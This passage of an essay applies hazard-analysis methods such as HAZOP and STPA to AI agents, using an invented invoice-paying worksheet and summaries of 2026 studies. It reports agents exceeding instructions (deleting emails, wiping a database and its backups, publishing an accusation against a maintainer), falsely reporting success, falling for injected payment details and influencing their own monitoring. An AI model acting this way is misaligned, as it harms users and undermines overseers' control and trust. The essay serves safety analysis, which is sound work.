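A simpler rule is that an agent must never enter a state it can't return from. This would forbid breaking the vase without anyone having to list vases, and it suits robots that practise unattended. But Ray and colleagues reject it as a general definition of safety because it also rules out good actions that are irreversible. For example, it would stop a delivery robot from handing over a parcel that it can't take back.

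The rule also permits harm that happens while a state lasts. A robot parked in front of a fire exit can always move away, but someone may need the exit before it does.

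## A HAZOP of an office assistant agent

A hazard study is one way to list the hazards that a cost function should penalize. OpenAI made an early attempt at one for Codex, a model that turned written descriptions into computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) includes a short hazard analysis of Codex, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), by Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, sets out the full method. Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had worked on Safety Gym.

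The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of what the model could do. A hazard study normally relies on engineers knowing a system's abilities and the ways it fails, and nobody yet knew these for a language model. The analysts then sorted the hazards by source and gave each a severity from 1 to 4 and a likelihood from A to E. In one hazard, a programmer's code already contains a bug and Codex adds more. They rated this 2B, which is unacceptable on their scale. They expected controls such as automatic code checkers to change the rating to 2C, which senior managers could accept or reject.

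Another row covers people who use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. It scored 1E, meaning the harm would be of the worst severity but was judged improbable because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that this risk might grow as the model improved. A plant's hazard table also goes out of date, but not because its steel vessels become more capable.

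Codex only offered code to a programmer, who could ignore it. An agent carries out a task itself, so a HAZOP can examine the task step by step. The worksheet below is an invented example of how a team might do this.

### Paying this month's invoices

Suppose a small company gives an assistant email, the shared files, a payment tool and a command line, which lets it run any program on the company's computer. A user types "Pay this month's supplier invoices." The task has about six steps, and each can be a node:

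1. collect the invoices from the mailbox
2. check each one against the order in the shared files
3. look up the supplier's bank details
4. send the payment
5. update the accounts, using a program run from the command line
6. email each supplier to confirm.

The design intent includes conditions that the request leaves out. It might be to pay each approved invoice once, in full, to the right supplier, by its due date, without telling anyone more than they need to know. Six variables seem to matter: recipient, amount, authority (what the agent has permission to do, and from whom), timing, information disclosed, and reversibility (how easily someone can undo the step). For timing, the guide words "less" and "more" become "early" and "late".

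| Row | Step | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect | Less amount | One invoice is in the spam folder | A supplier goes unpaid and charges a late fee |
| 2 | Check | No authority | Nobody approved the order | The company pays for goods it never agreed to buy |
| 3 | Look up | Other recipient | An email announces "new bank details" and the agent believes it | A fraudster gets the money |
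| 4 | Pay | More amount | The agent reads £1,250.00 as £125,000 | The company overpays by £123,750 |
| 5 | Pay | More amount | The payment tool times out and the agent tries again | The company pays twice |
| 6 | Pay | Early | The agent pays before anyone has inspected the delivery | The company has paid for faulty goods |
| 7 | Pay | Less reversibility | The agent picks an instant transfer over one the bank can recall | Nobody can undo a mistake |
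| 8 | Update | More authority | The program runs with administrator rights | It overwrites records from other months |
| 9 | Update | No reversibility | Nobody copied the accounts first | Nobody can restore the lost records |
| 10 | Confirm | More information disclosed | The agent attaches the whole payment list | Suppliers see what their competitors charge |

None of this takes much knowledge of AI. Criminals were sending false bank details by email long before agents existed, and an experienced accounts clerk could have written most of the table. Rows 4 and 5 have the same deviation but need different remedies, because a limit on the size of each payment would stop the failure in row 4 but not the one in row 5.

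### From rows to rules

Several rows turn into constraints easily:

| Row | Constraint | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pay only accounts in the supplier register, which the agent can't edit | Yes |
| 4 | No payment may exceed the order total, or £10,000 | Yes |
| 5 | No invoice may have two payments | Yes |
| 7 | Every payment waits four hours, during which the user can cancel it | Yes |
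| 8 | The program may write only to this month's accounts | Yes |
| 6 | Do not pay for a faulty delivery | Only if someone records the inspection |
| 10 | Do not tell a supplier what it should not know | Not without judgement |

The rule for row 3 might become a cost function that adds 1 for every payment to an unregistered account, with the total limited to zero. The four-hour wait plays the same role in this task as the relief valve does on the separator.

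An exact rule can still fail if its data are wrong, so the checking program for row 4 has to read the order itself. If it relied on a total that the agent had copied into a form, and the agent had misread £95.00 as £9,500, the payment would match the form and fall below the £10,000 ceiling, and the program would approve it. A written limit at Texas City would have had the same weakness, because it would have relied on a faulty level reading.

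Row 10 is harder. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rule of this kind exact. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

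Doshi and colleagues used STPA to derive, from the user's interest in privacy, a requirement that such emails contain no private information unless the user agrees. They then replaced this requirement with rules a program can enforce. All details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, anything derived from private information is also private, and an email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. Each piece of data needs a label, such as "public", "private" or "unsure", and the program asks the user when the label is "unsure".

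This moves the judgement from checking the email to assigning the label. A person or model must still decide whether the supplier's own discount is private to that supplier. Treating everything as private by default is safer, but would also block harmless remarks.

With their four kinds of rule, the program can block a flow of data or a sequence of tool calls, require it, allow it without asking, or allow it only after the user confirms. Rules of different kinds can conflict. One of their rules requires an email to every attendee after each change to an event, while a cautious option they mention blocks email once the agent has listed the user's events. An agent that must list events to find a scheduling clash could not obey both. The two rules for the gas outlet at Moerdijk conflicted in a similar way.

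Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their agent with a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found leaks of private data, and with them it found none. The search is exhaustive up to that length, but it covers only the tools and hazards in the model. They chose a narrow agent because they think precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose one.

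### Counting prompts and sequences

A HAZOP of a plant with 40 nodes, six variables and seven guide words gives 40 × 6 × 7 = 1,680 prompts. The invoice task gives 6 × 6 × 7 = 252, so judged by the number of prompts, the agent is easier to study.

The number of possible behaviours is huge for the plant as well as the agent. With 20 tools and 30 steps, the agent can make 20³⁰ different sequences of tool calls, or about 10³⁹, without counting differences in what it writes in an email. If each of the plant's 40 × 6 = 240 variables can be low, normal or high, the plant has 3²⁴⁰ combinations, which is more than 10¹¹⁴. Neither total means much, since most of the agent's sequences are nonsense and physics rules out most of the plant's combinations.

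The agent is harder to study than a plant, partly because each study covers so little. A company runs a plant for years after a team studies it. Primatech allows two to four hours for a node of medium complexity, so the six invoice steps would take a team 12 to 24 hours, and the result would cover one request. Invoices come round every month, but a request such as "Sort out the mess on the Leeds account" may never come up again in the same form.

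The guide words also sort an agent's behaviour less well than a plant's. "More pressure" groups together states that are dangerous for much the same reason, but "more email" covers both a harmless reminder and a leak of the payroll. Labels on data sort the agent's behaviour better. A label for private data divides all 10³⁹ sequences into those where the agent has read something private and those where it hasn't, and a simple rule can forbid sending email afterwards without using any other information about the sequence. But a label helps only with the harm it describes, and somebody has to think of that harm first.

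### Where the guide words stop working

Guide words describe deviations from a design intent, but an agent's intent is set only when the user makes each request. The invoice worksheet can't include "the user said to leave Harrison's invoice until Friday", because the user hasn't said it yet.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, show how much work it takes to specify the intent. They built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task they wrote a separate "contract" with three parts: the instruction, what counts as completing it, and the forbidden actions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the forbidden action is posting there in the user's name.

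The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks put agents under pressure to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. But a run counted only if the agent took an action on that task's forbidden list, so other kinds of overstepping went unrecorded. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

The agent also chooses its own steps, so the six nodes above are a guess. If an invoice won't open, the agent might download a program to read it, and nobody will have studied that step. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can in principle check a predictable agent by examining every pair of state and action, but not an agent built on a generative model, which plans as it goes. The paper adds that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action,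 then rephrase it to itself until it no longer looks forbidden.

The guide word "other than" is supposed to cover deviations that the other guide words miss. For a pipe, there are fairly few of these, such as the wrong liquid. For an agent, it covers everything except the right action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a review of 81 failures, includes a case in which a maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. A team applying "other than" to the step "submit the code" would probably have listed the wrong file or the wrong project and missed this hazard, even though the guide word technically covers it.

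Whether an action does harm often depends on circumstances outside the step. Deleting an old contract is routine unless a lawsuit has just begun. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about household robots. Analysts have traditionally listed hazards for a fixed set of functions, but a robot that takes open-ended instructions has no fixed set. The paper's program breaks each instruction into risk factors and considers up to three together. For a robot carrying hot soup near a child, it finds that an emergency stop to avoid the child can spill the soup on them.

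Thirty factors give 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,525 combinations of up to three factors, which is few enough for a program to go through. But experts had to write the rules for which properties make an object or person risky, so the search, like Ladkin's method, can't go beyond the experts' vocabulary.

Individually permitted steps can also combine to cause harm. Bellay and colleagues call such combinations "mosaic actions". The office assistant may read the price list and may email suppliers, and reviewers working row by row could pass both. But if it reads the list and then emails a supplier, that supplier may learn what its rivals charge.

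### Twelve types of failure in HINTBench

Researchers have listed agents' failures without using HAZOP, so their lists can serve as a check on the worksheet. The check is lenient because anyone who writes such a worksheet in late 2026 has probably read about similar failures. Hindsight also weakens the scoring below, as it did the Finnish judges' scoring.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents go wrong when nobody attacks them. The benchmark contains 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps; 536 are synthetic, and 60 are reconstructions of patterns from safety audits of office agents. At least one step is unsafe in 430 of the records. To make the unsafe synthetic records, Wang and colleagues introduced one to three errors into safe ones, then kept only those that three annotators all accepted. They derived twelve types of failure by comparing the direct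 causes of failures in real runs.

| Type of failure | Example | In the worksheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or person | Sends meeting notes to Alice and also to an outside client | Yes (rows 3, 8, 10) |
| Breaks a stated prohibition | Sends an email the user wanted only as a draft | In general terms (row 6) |
| Does more than asked | Books a hotel when asked to compare three | In general terms (row 8) |
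| Misjudges a tool | Tries to edit a document it can only read | No |
| Calls a tool wrongly | Omits a required field, so the tool uses a wrong default | In general terms (row 4) |
| Unsupported claim | Reports that the rent is paid without checking | No |
| Contradicts the evidence | Reports a price of $90 when the tool returned $120 | Yes (row 4) |
| Acts before a condition is met | Cancels a hotel before confirming that another has room | Yes (row 6) |
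| Skips confirmation | Transfers money without confirming the account and amount | In general terms (row 3) |
| Carries on after an error | Arranges a shipment after the payment timed out | In general terms (row 5) |
| Loses track | Sets up a second recurring rent payment | Yes (row 5) |
| False report of success | Reports an email as sent when sending failed | No |

The worksheet has a specific row for four of the twelve types, a general one for five and none for three. Working through all 252 prompts would help. For example, "no authority" at the accounts step might well lead a team to consider an agent that tries to edit a file it can only read, which is one of the three missing types. The other two are missing because none of the six variables covers whether what the agent tells the user is true. A team could stretch "other than information disclosed" to cover false statements, just as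 the Richmond team could have treated sulphur content as a variable.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can spot these failures in the records, which matters for rules like row 10 that need a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, compared with 91 for trained people. No model scored above 38 at finding the unsafe steps and naming the exact type of failure, while people scored 73. A monitor meant to prevent harm must also decide before the run is over. When the models saw each unsafe run only up to its first unsafe action, mixed with an equal number of safe extracts, the most accurate model was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

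### Four hazards and 16 models

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measured how everyday hazards affect an agent's success rate. They took 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and made up to six versions of each: one with no hazards, one for each of four hazards, and one with all the hazards together. The user's instruction and the correct result are the same in every version of a task, so any drop in success comes from the hazards.

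| Hazard | Example, for the task "change my Venmo password" | Clean-version successes lost | In the worksheet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A friend emails to suggest a different password | 42.2% | In general terms (row 2) |
| Fault | The app returns an error without showing whether the change went through | 21.8% | Yes (row 5) |
| Boundary | Another friend wants the new password by text message, which the task does not require | 19.3% | In general terms (rows 8, 10) |
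| Injection | An email posing as Venmo asks for the new password | 9.7% | Yes (row 3) |

With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The strongest models' rates also fell, from 96.6% to 56.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 90.8% to 72.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which handled the hazards best.

In one case that matches row 5 almost exactly, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned an error. On one attempt, the model checked its past payments, saw the $200 and moved on. On another, it paid the same person again. The benchmark's original scoring program passed both attempts because it checked who had received money and that each payment was $200, but not how many payments each person got. Training an agent against that program would not have penalized it for paying twice.

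The worksheet covers these four hazards fairly well, and row 10 covers the leak of sensitive information, which Lia and Dipta left for future work. But its biggest gap is false reports, the most common failure in their results. Agents wrongly claimed success, or claimed to have done something they had not, in 27.4% of clean runs and 61.4% of runs with all the hazards. A false report is especially damaging because the user is often the last safeguard, and a user who believes the invoices are paid won't check.

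Their results also suggest how much a study of one deviation at a time can miss. Up to 18.9% of the failures in the combined version did not occur in any of the matching single-hazard versions. Adding up the effects of single hazards can also overstate their combined effect. The separate losses from the four hazards add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the combined loss is only 38.2, apparently because different hazards often spoil the same tasks.

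### Three accidents

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real one was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its working memory. T2's chemist had similarly tested his process in a reactor too small to show the problem.

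A HAZOP of "suggest what to delete" would very likely have found the hazard, since the deviation "more authority" describes an agent that deletes things itself. The cause is much harder to find, because a team that lists the steps of the task has no node for the agent summarising its own instructions.

In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a start-up, when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the backups as well. Rows 8 and 9 describe nearly the same damage, but row 8 lists the cause as rights that somebody gave to a program. Its constraint applies only to that program,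 so it would not restrict an agent that picks up a stray key.

The third accident would not have appeared in the worksheet. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an agent was correcting a financial company's ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, costing about $50,000. The worksheet's "amount" variable covers payments to suppliers, not the cost of running the agent. A limit on that cost is easy to write once someone has thought to include it as a variable.

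### Listing what is permitted

A developer can also list only what the agent may do, as the essay on nearest unblocked strategies recommends. The supplier register in row 3 is already such a list.

The biggest change for the invoice task would be to replace the command line, which permits nearly everything, with one program that records a payment in this month's accounts. The agent could read the mailbox but not delete from it. It could email suppliers only by filling in a template with the invoice number, amount and date. These limits would deal with rows 8 and 10 without requiring any judgement about what a supplier should know.

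Yue's inbox task only required reading emails, so read-only access would have prevented the deletions without interfering with the task. The PocketOS case is less encouraging because an agent can do anything allowed by the keys it can reach, regardless of the restrictions its developer has listed. The database itself therefore has to reject unsafe requests.

The permitted list limits what the agent can do. It can't pay a new supplier until someone adds the account to the register, answer a supplier who writes back to query the amount, or sort out the Leeds account. Doshi and colleagues accept these limits and recommend narrow agents for jobs such as rescheduling meetings. The list solves the problem mainly by replacing an open-ended agent with a narrow one, so it doesn't suit someone who wanted an open-ended agent.

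Most developers would rather let the agent attempt more and have a person approve anything irreversible. Some evidence supports this approach. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. This is only a correlation, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask.

However, people are not very reliable approvers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action themselves, another had a model review each action, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things,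 and reading private data.

The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan's counts imply that they stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, and that the group that judged every action stopped only about 60%. Participants might be more careful with their own money, but they might also become less careful after a month of approving requests.

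Developers can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. A deleted file can go to a folder that empties after 30 days, an email can wait as a draft, and a payment can wait four hours. The user then needs to approve only the remaining actions, which for the invoice task could be a single list of payments at the end of the month.

Users seem to want agents to ask more questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of them, took consequential steps without asking in another 4.2%, and asked unnecessarily in only 1.2%. The last figure may be low because today's agents seldom ask, and it would probably rise if developers required approval for every irreversible step.

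## A systems-safety study of a coding agent

The HAZOP of the invoice task covered what one agent might do wrong. Other hazards arise in the organisation that runs the agent, for example when the agent produces more code than the staff can review. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such hazards at an imaginary company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and lets its own agent write and run code.

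The agent can change the company's software and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test later models. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They point out that this state can develop gradually, without a dramatic failure.

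### Why the study rejected HAZOP

Carlucci and colleagues reject HAZOP in half a sentence, arguing that it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not allow for a system that works against its controls. They also reject fault trees, which assume a clear triggering event, and numerical risk estimates, because no catastrophic loss of control has yet happened from which to estimate a rate.

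The objection about nodes is right for the agent, whose intent changes with every request, but it is weaker for the company. "A reviewer checks each change before it joins the shared code" is a clear intent, and the guide words give sensible deviations, such as no review, a late review, or a review of only part of the change. Carlucci and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't tell from their study whether HAZOP would have done worse. The objection about working against controls also applies to one of the methods they chose, which they acknowledge assumes that people and systems are doing their best.

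### Three methods and a composite company

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) identifies responsibilities and feedback missing from a description of how an organisation should run. STPA identifies control actions that could lead to a hazard. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how variations in everyday work could combine to create a dangerous state without any failure.

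Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents. They based their hypothetical company on the safety frameworks, risk reports and other publications of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on California and European law, and on research on controlling AI agents. They assumed the company already monitors its agents, has people review code, restricts what agents can run, and investigates incidents.

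STECA found about 50 gaps in this published record. The documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, so most of the gaps there concern whether the controls are adequate, for example whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. Higher up, the documents often fail to say who is responsible. They name nobody to do four things:

- maintain the policy on what the agent may access
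- assess catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- pause or restrict a model when confidence in it falls
- report incidents to the regulator.

California requires the risk assessment and the incident reports by law. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have given someone these jobs without publishing that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version newer than the one they read, fills part of one gap by giving the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

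Another reported gap is doubtful. According to the study, the documents name an officer who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. But in the study's own table, the same officer decides whether to "authorise or restrict" deployment. The claim holds only for an urgent pause, for which the table names nobody.

### Six losses and eight hazards

The STPA began with six losses the company could suffer: intellectual property, integrity about ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and human control over its infrastructure and code. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, because including its losses would have blurred the boundary of the system. The choice is defensible, but an injury to an outsider then enters the analysis only if it also causes the company one of these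 losses.

The table below lists the eight hazards that could lead to these losses. The right-hand column is an estimate of what someone would need in order to check for each hazard.

| Hazard | What a check would need |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires | Its permissions, and a judgement of what the task requires |
| 2. The company adopts the agent's work without effective independent checks | Review records, and a judgement of what counts as effective |
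| 3. Important monitoring data reach people only after automatic filtering | A description of how the company handles the data |
| 4. Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | Tests of the model and of the safeguards |
| 5. The agent's task goes beyond what the company has validated | A written limit on validated tasks |
| 6. The agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem | Timings for the agent and for its overseers |
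| 7. The agent influences the tests, monitoring or training data used to assess it | Records of who or what produced them |
| 8. The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown | A trial shutdown |

All of these checks required information beyond the agent's behaviour. A program could make some of them, but only after someone had supplied information about the company or defined the task.

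### From hazard 4 to a constraint

The study's FRAM analysis describes one way hazard 4 can arise. When a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Shell made a similar mistake at Moerdijk when it assumed that an altered catalyst would behave like the old one.

From hazard 4, Carlucci and colleagues derived three constraints, which in shortened form are:

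1. Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If they fall short, the company must detect this, then either improve them or limit the model to what they can handle.
3. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and keep it stopped until tests show that the safeguards are adequate.

These are sensible duties for a company, but a developer could not give them to the agent as a cost function. Suppose two companies use the same model, and each company's agent is about to run the same program on the same file. One company has tested its safeguards on this model, while the other still relies on safeguards built for a weaker one. Only the second company is in the hazardous state, but the two agents are in the same state and about to take the same action, so any cost function of state and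 action gives both the same number.

A developer could add its safeguards to the state. If *K* is the model's capability and *G* is the greatest capability the safeguards can handle, the cost function would be positive whenever *K* > *G*. But nobody has a common scale for measuring *K* and *G*. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

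Even with a common scale, penalising the agent would make little sense, because improving the safeguards is the company's job and an agent that adjusted them itself would create hazard 7.

The second constraint can still lead to a rule for the agent. If the company has tested its safeguards only on tasks of up to an hour, a program can stop every task after an hour. Waymo similarly kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. The rule is easy to check, but the one-hour limit comes from the company's tests, and the STPA can't supply it.

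### Organisational and agent-level constraints

An *organisational constraint* is something a company must do or maintain, while an *agent-level constraint* limits what the agent may do. Most of the study's STPA concerns organisations. Of its 22 unsafe control actions, 16 belong to engineers or the oversight team, such as stopping an agent too late, and six belong to the agent.

One of those six is writing code after an engineer has told the agent to stop, and a program can easily detect this. Another is running commands that go beyond the task. To detect that, someone must first define what the task covers, as Zhang and colleagues did in their contracts.

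Some organisational constraints are specific. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company will count it as crossed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. This test is numerical, but no single action by an agent could fail it.

Some constraints need rewriting before anyone can check them. For hazard 6, Carlucci and colleagues require the delay in detecting and stopping a problem to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. A workable version would require every action to stay reversible for longer than the overseers need to respond. The study suggests holding back the agent's output until the overseers catch up. The four-hour wait on payments in the invoice example is a rule of this kind.

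Doshi and colleagues got enforceable rules from STPA mainly because they studied a much narrower agent. Their calendar agent has three tools and one job, so "send an email" is a control action with a recipient and labelled contents. In the coding study, the control action "write code" covers every program the agent could write.

Some software needs both types of constraint. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. It derives 21 principles for the analysis that the tool writes and eight for the machinery around it, and links them to the specific code that enforces them. An organisational duty can therefore become a rule in a program if it concerns the software, but a duty to appoint someone with the authority to pause a model cannot.

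### What the study leaves untested

Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive". They expect that different analysts reading the same documents would draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make analysts' judgements open to inspection but don't remove them. This variation is still a serious obstacle to completeness, because if two teams' hazard sets differ in more than wording, at least one team has missed a hazard.

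The study has no reference list of hazards to compare with its own, so nobody can calculate what share of all hazards it found. It also can't show that its list is sufficient. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards because public documents don't reveal how often anything goes wrong. They also have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs at a real company.

The study has at least one visible omission, since it leaves the column for actions that last too long or stop too soon blank for all seven control actions. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step, like the one that ran up a $50,000 bill because of an empty value, would have fit there. Carlucci and colleagues say that a full application would find more unsafe actions, so the blank column may only reflect the limits of a demonstration.

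The study concentrates on management and information, where the Finnish judges found hazard methods weakest. Carlucci and colleagues list many causes of this type, such as a reviewer who assumes that someone else is checking. Testing a model on its own would not reveal that nobody is responsible for updating its permissions.

### Other applications of STPA to AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts, similar to HAZOP's guide words, for analysts who already use STPA. One prompt is that the AI may process information faster than the person controlling it, and another is that safety constraints may be missing because regulation has fallen behind. The two studies are not independent, since Sean Fillingham is an author of both.

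The table covers one simple case, where people control a working system that contains an AI model. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, people who deliberately undermine control, and AI that modifies its own training. Barrett and colleagues say the table is not exhaustive and that they know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that guarantees finding every hazard.

In the worked rows, the hazard is "System safety constraint X not met". The prompts can help the analyst explain why people might fail to enforce a constraint, but the analyst has to write the constraint first.

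Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems and used the experience to write PHASE, a procedure for AI. The first system warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, the second sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third turns text into images that artists use to plan videos.

All four stages of STPA carried over, with some changes. In the first stage, Rismani and colleagues counted more than injury and damage as losses. For the image generator, they included loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which are much harder to measure than a harmful dose of insulin. In the second stage, they allowed a component's role to change. A sepsis warning normally supports a doctor's decision, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the warning system in effect controls the doctor. The third stage needed the least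 change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended on its social setting. In the fourth stage, they added scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards, which are similar to hazard 4.

Open-ended use caused Rismani and colleagues the most trouble when they drew the system's boundary. People can use an image generator for almost anything, and the researchers found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew it around making and publishing one particular product, such as a storyboard. This is a reasonable way to study one use, but it does not produce a list of unsafe states for an agent with open-ended uses.

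Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with experts. They did not compare their procedure with another method on the same system, so it is unclear how many of the hazards people would have found in an ordinary discussion.

### Capabilities and hazards

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Without one, Mylius argues, a developer can't be highly confident that it has found every significant risk. That is probably true, but HAZOP's record shows that a systematic method doesn't justify such confidence either.

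A better argument for STPA is that it may find useful things with little effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They estimated in hindsight that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate concerns the service's reliability rather than an AI agent.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Engineers normally begin one by identifying hazards, and they maintain it from the start of design until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on dangerous capabilities and the decision to deploy a finished model. They point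 out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

A capability is something a model can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The corresponding hazard, as the term is used here, might be that a member of the public can get this help with no effective safeguard in the way. The distinction matters because the same capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

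Feakins and colleagues don't keep to this distinction themselves. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, which could include a capability, and one of the two "hazardous events" in their worked example is a model's capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also admit it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. For example, they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide.

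The developers' current frameworks partly answer these criticisms. Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Reliance and access describe how an organisation uses a model, so this threshold is close to a hazard. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how it chose which threats to assess and how much risk remains after its safeguards. The policy does not require HAZOP, STPA or any other particular method for choosing threats.

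OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework covers both misuse and loss of control, and the foundation of the company's approach is still its earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is organised around categories of capability. OpenAI applied the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, when it concluded from expert assessments and tests of its forthcoming model Astra that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

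Starting from capabilities spares a developer from listing every way someone might use them. A model that can't help design a pathogen can't do so in any scenario, including those nobody has imagined. Kletz's advice to keep smaller stocks of dangerous chemicals worked for the same reason.

The approach is much less useful against harms that require only ordinary abilities. For example, an agent that can pay a supplier once can also pay it twice, so no capability threshold would separate the correct payment from the duplicate. Anthropic says its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

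## Hazard lists written by language models

A HAZOP team would need 12 to 24 hours to study the six-step invoice task, so no company could study every request its agent receives this way. A language model is fast enough to attempt this. Liang and Sin report producing about 200 worksheet rows for a chemical process in 20 minutes in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*. Human teams also leave many scenarios for a model to add. Even the best team studying the separator missed 35 of 54.

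A longer list helps only if it includes hazards that people missed and a reader can find them among the implausible entries. A model that checks the work of other analysts, human or machine, must also tend to miss different hazards than they do.

### Programs that searched a model of the plant

According to Pasman and Rogers, real attempts to automate HAZOP began in the late 1980s, led by Frank Lees at Loughborough University in England. The early programs applied written rules. Later ones, including Loughborough's AutoHAZID, searched a *signed directed graph*, a network in which each arrow shows whether an increase in one variable raises or lowers another.

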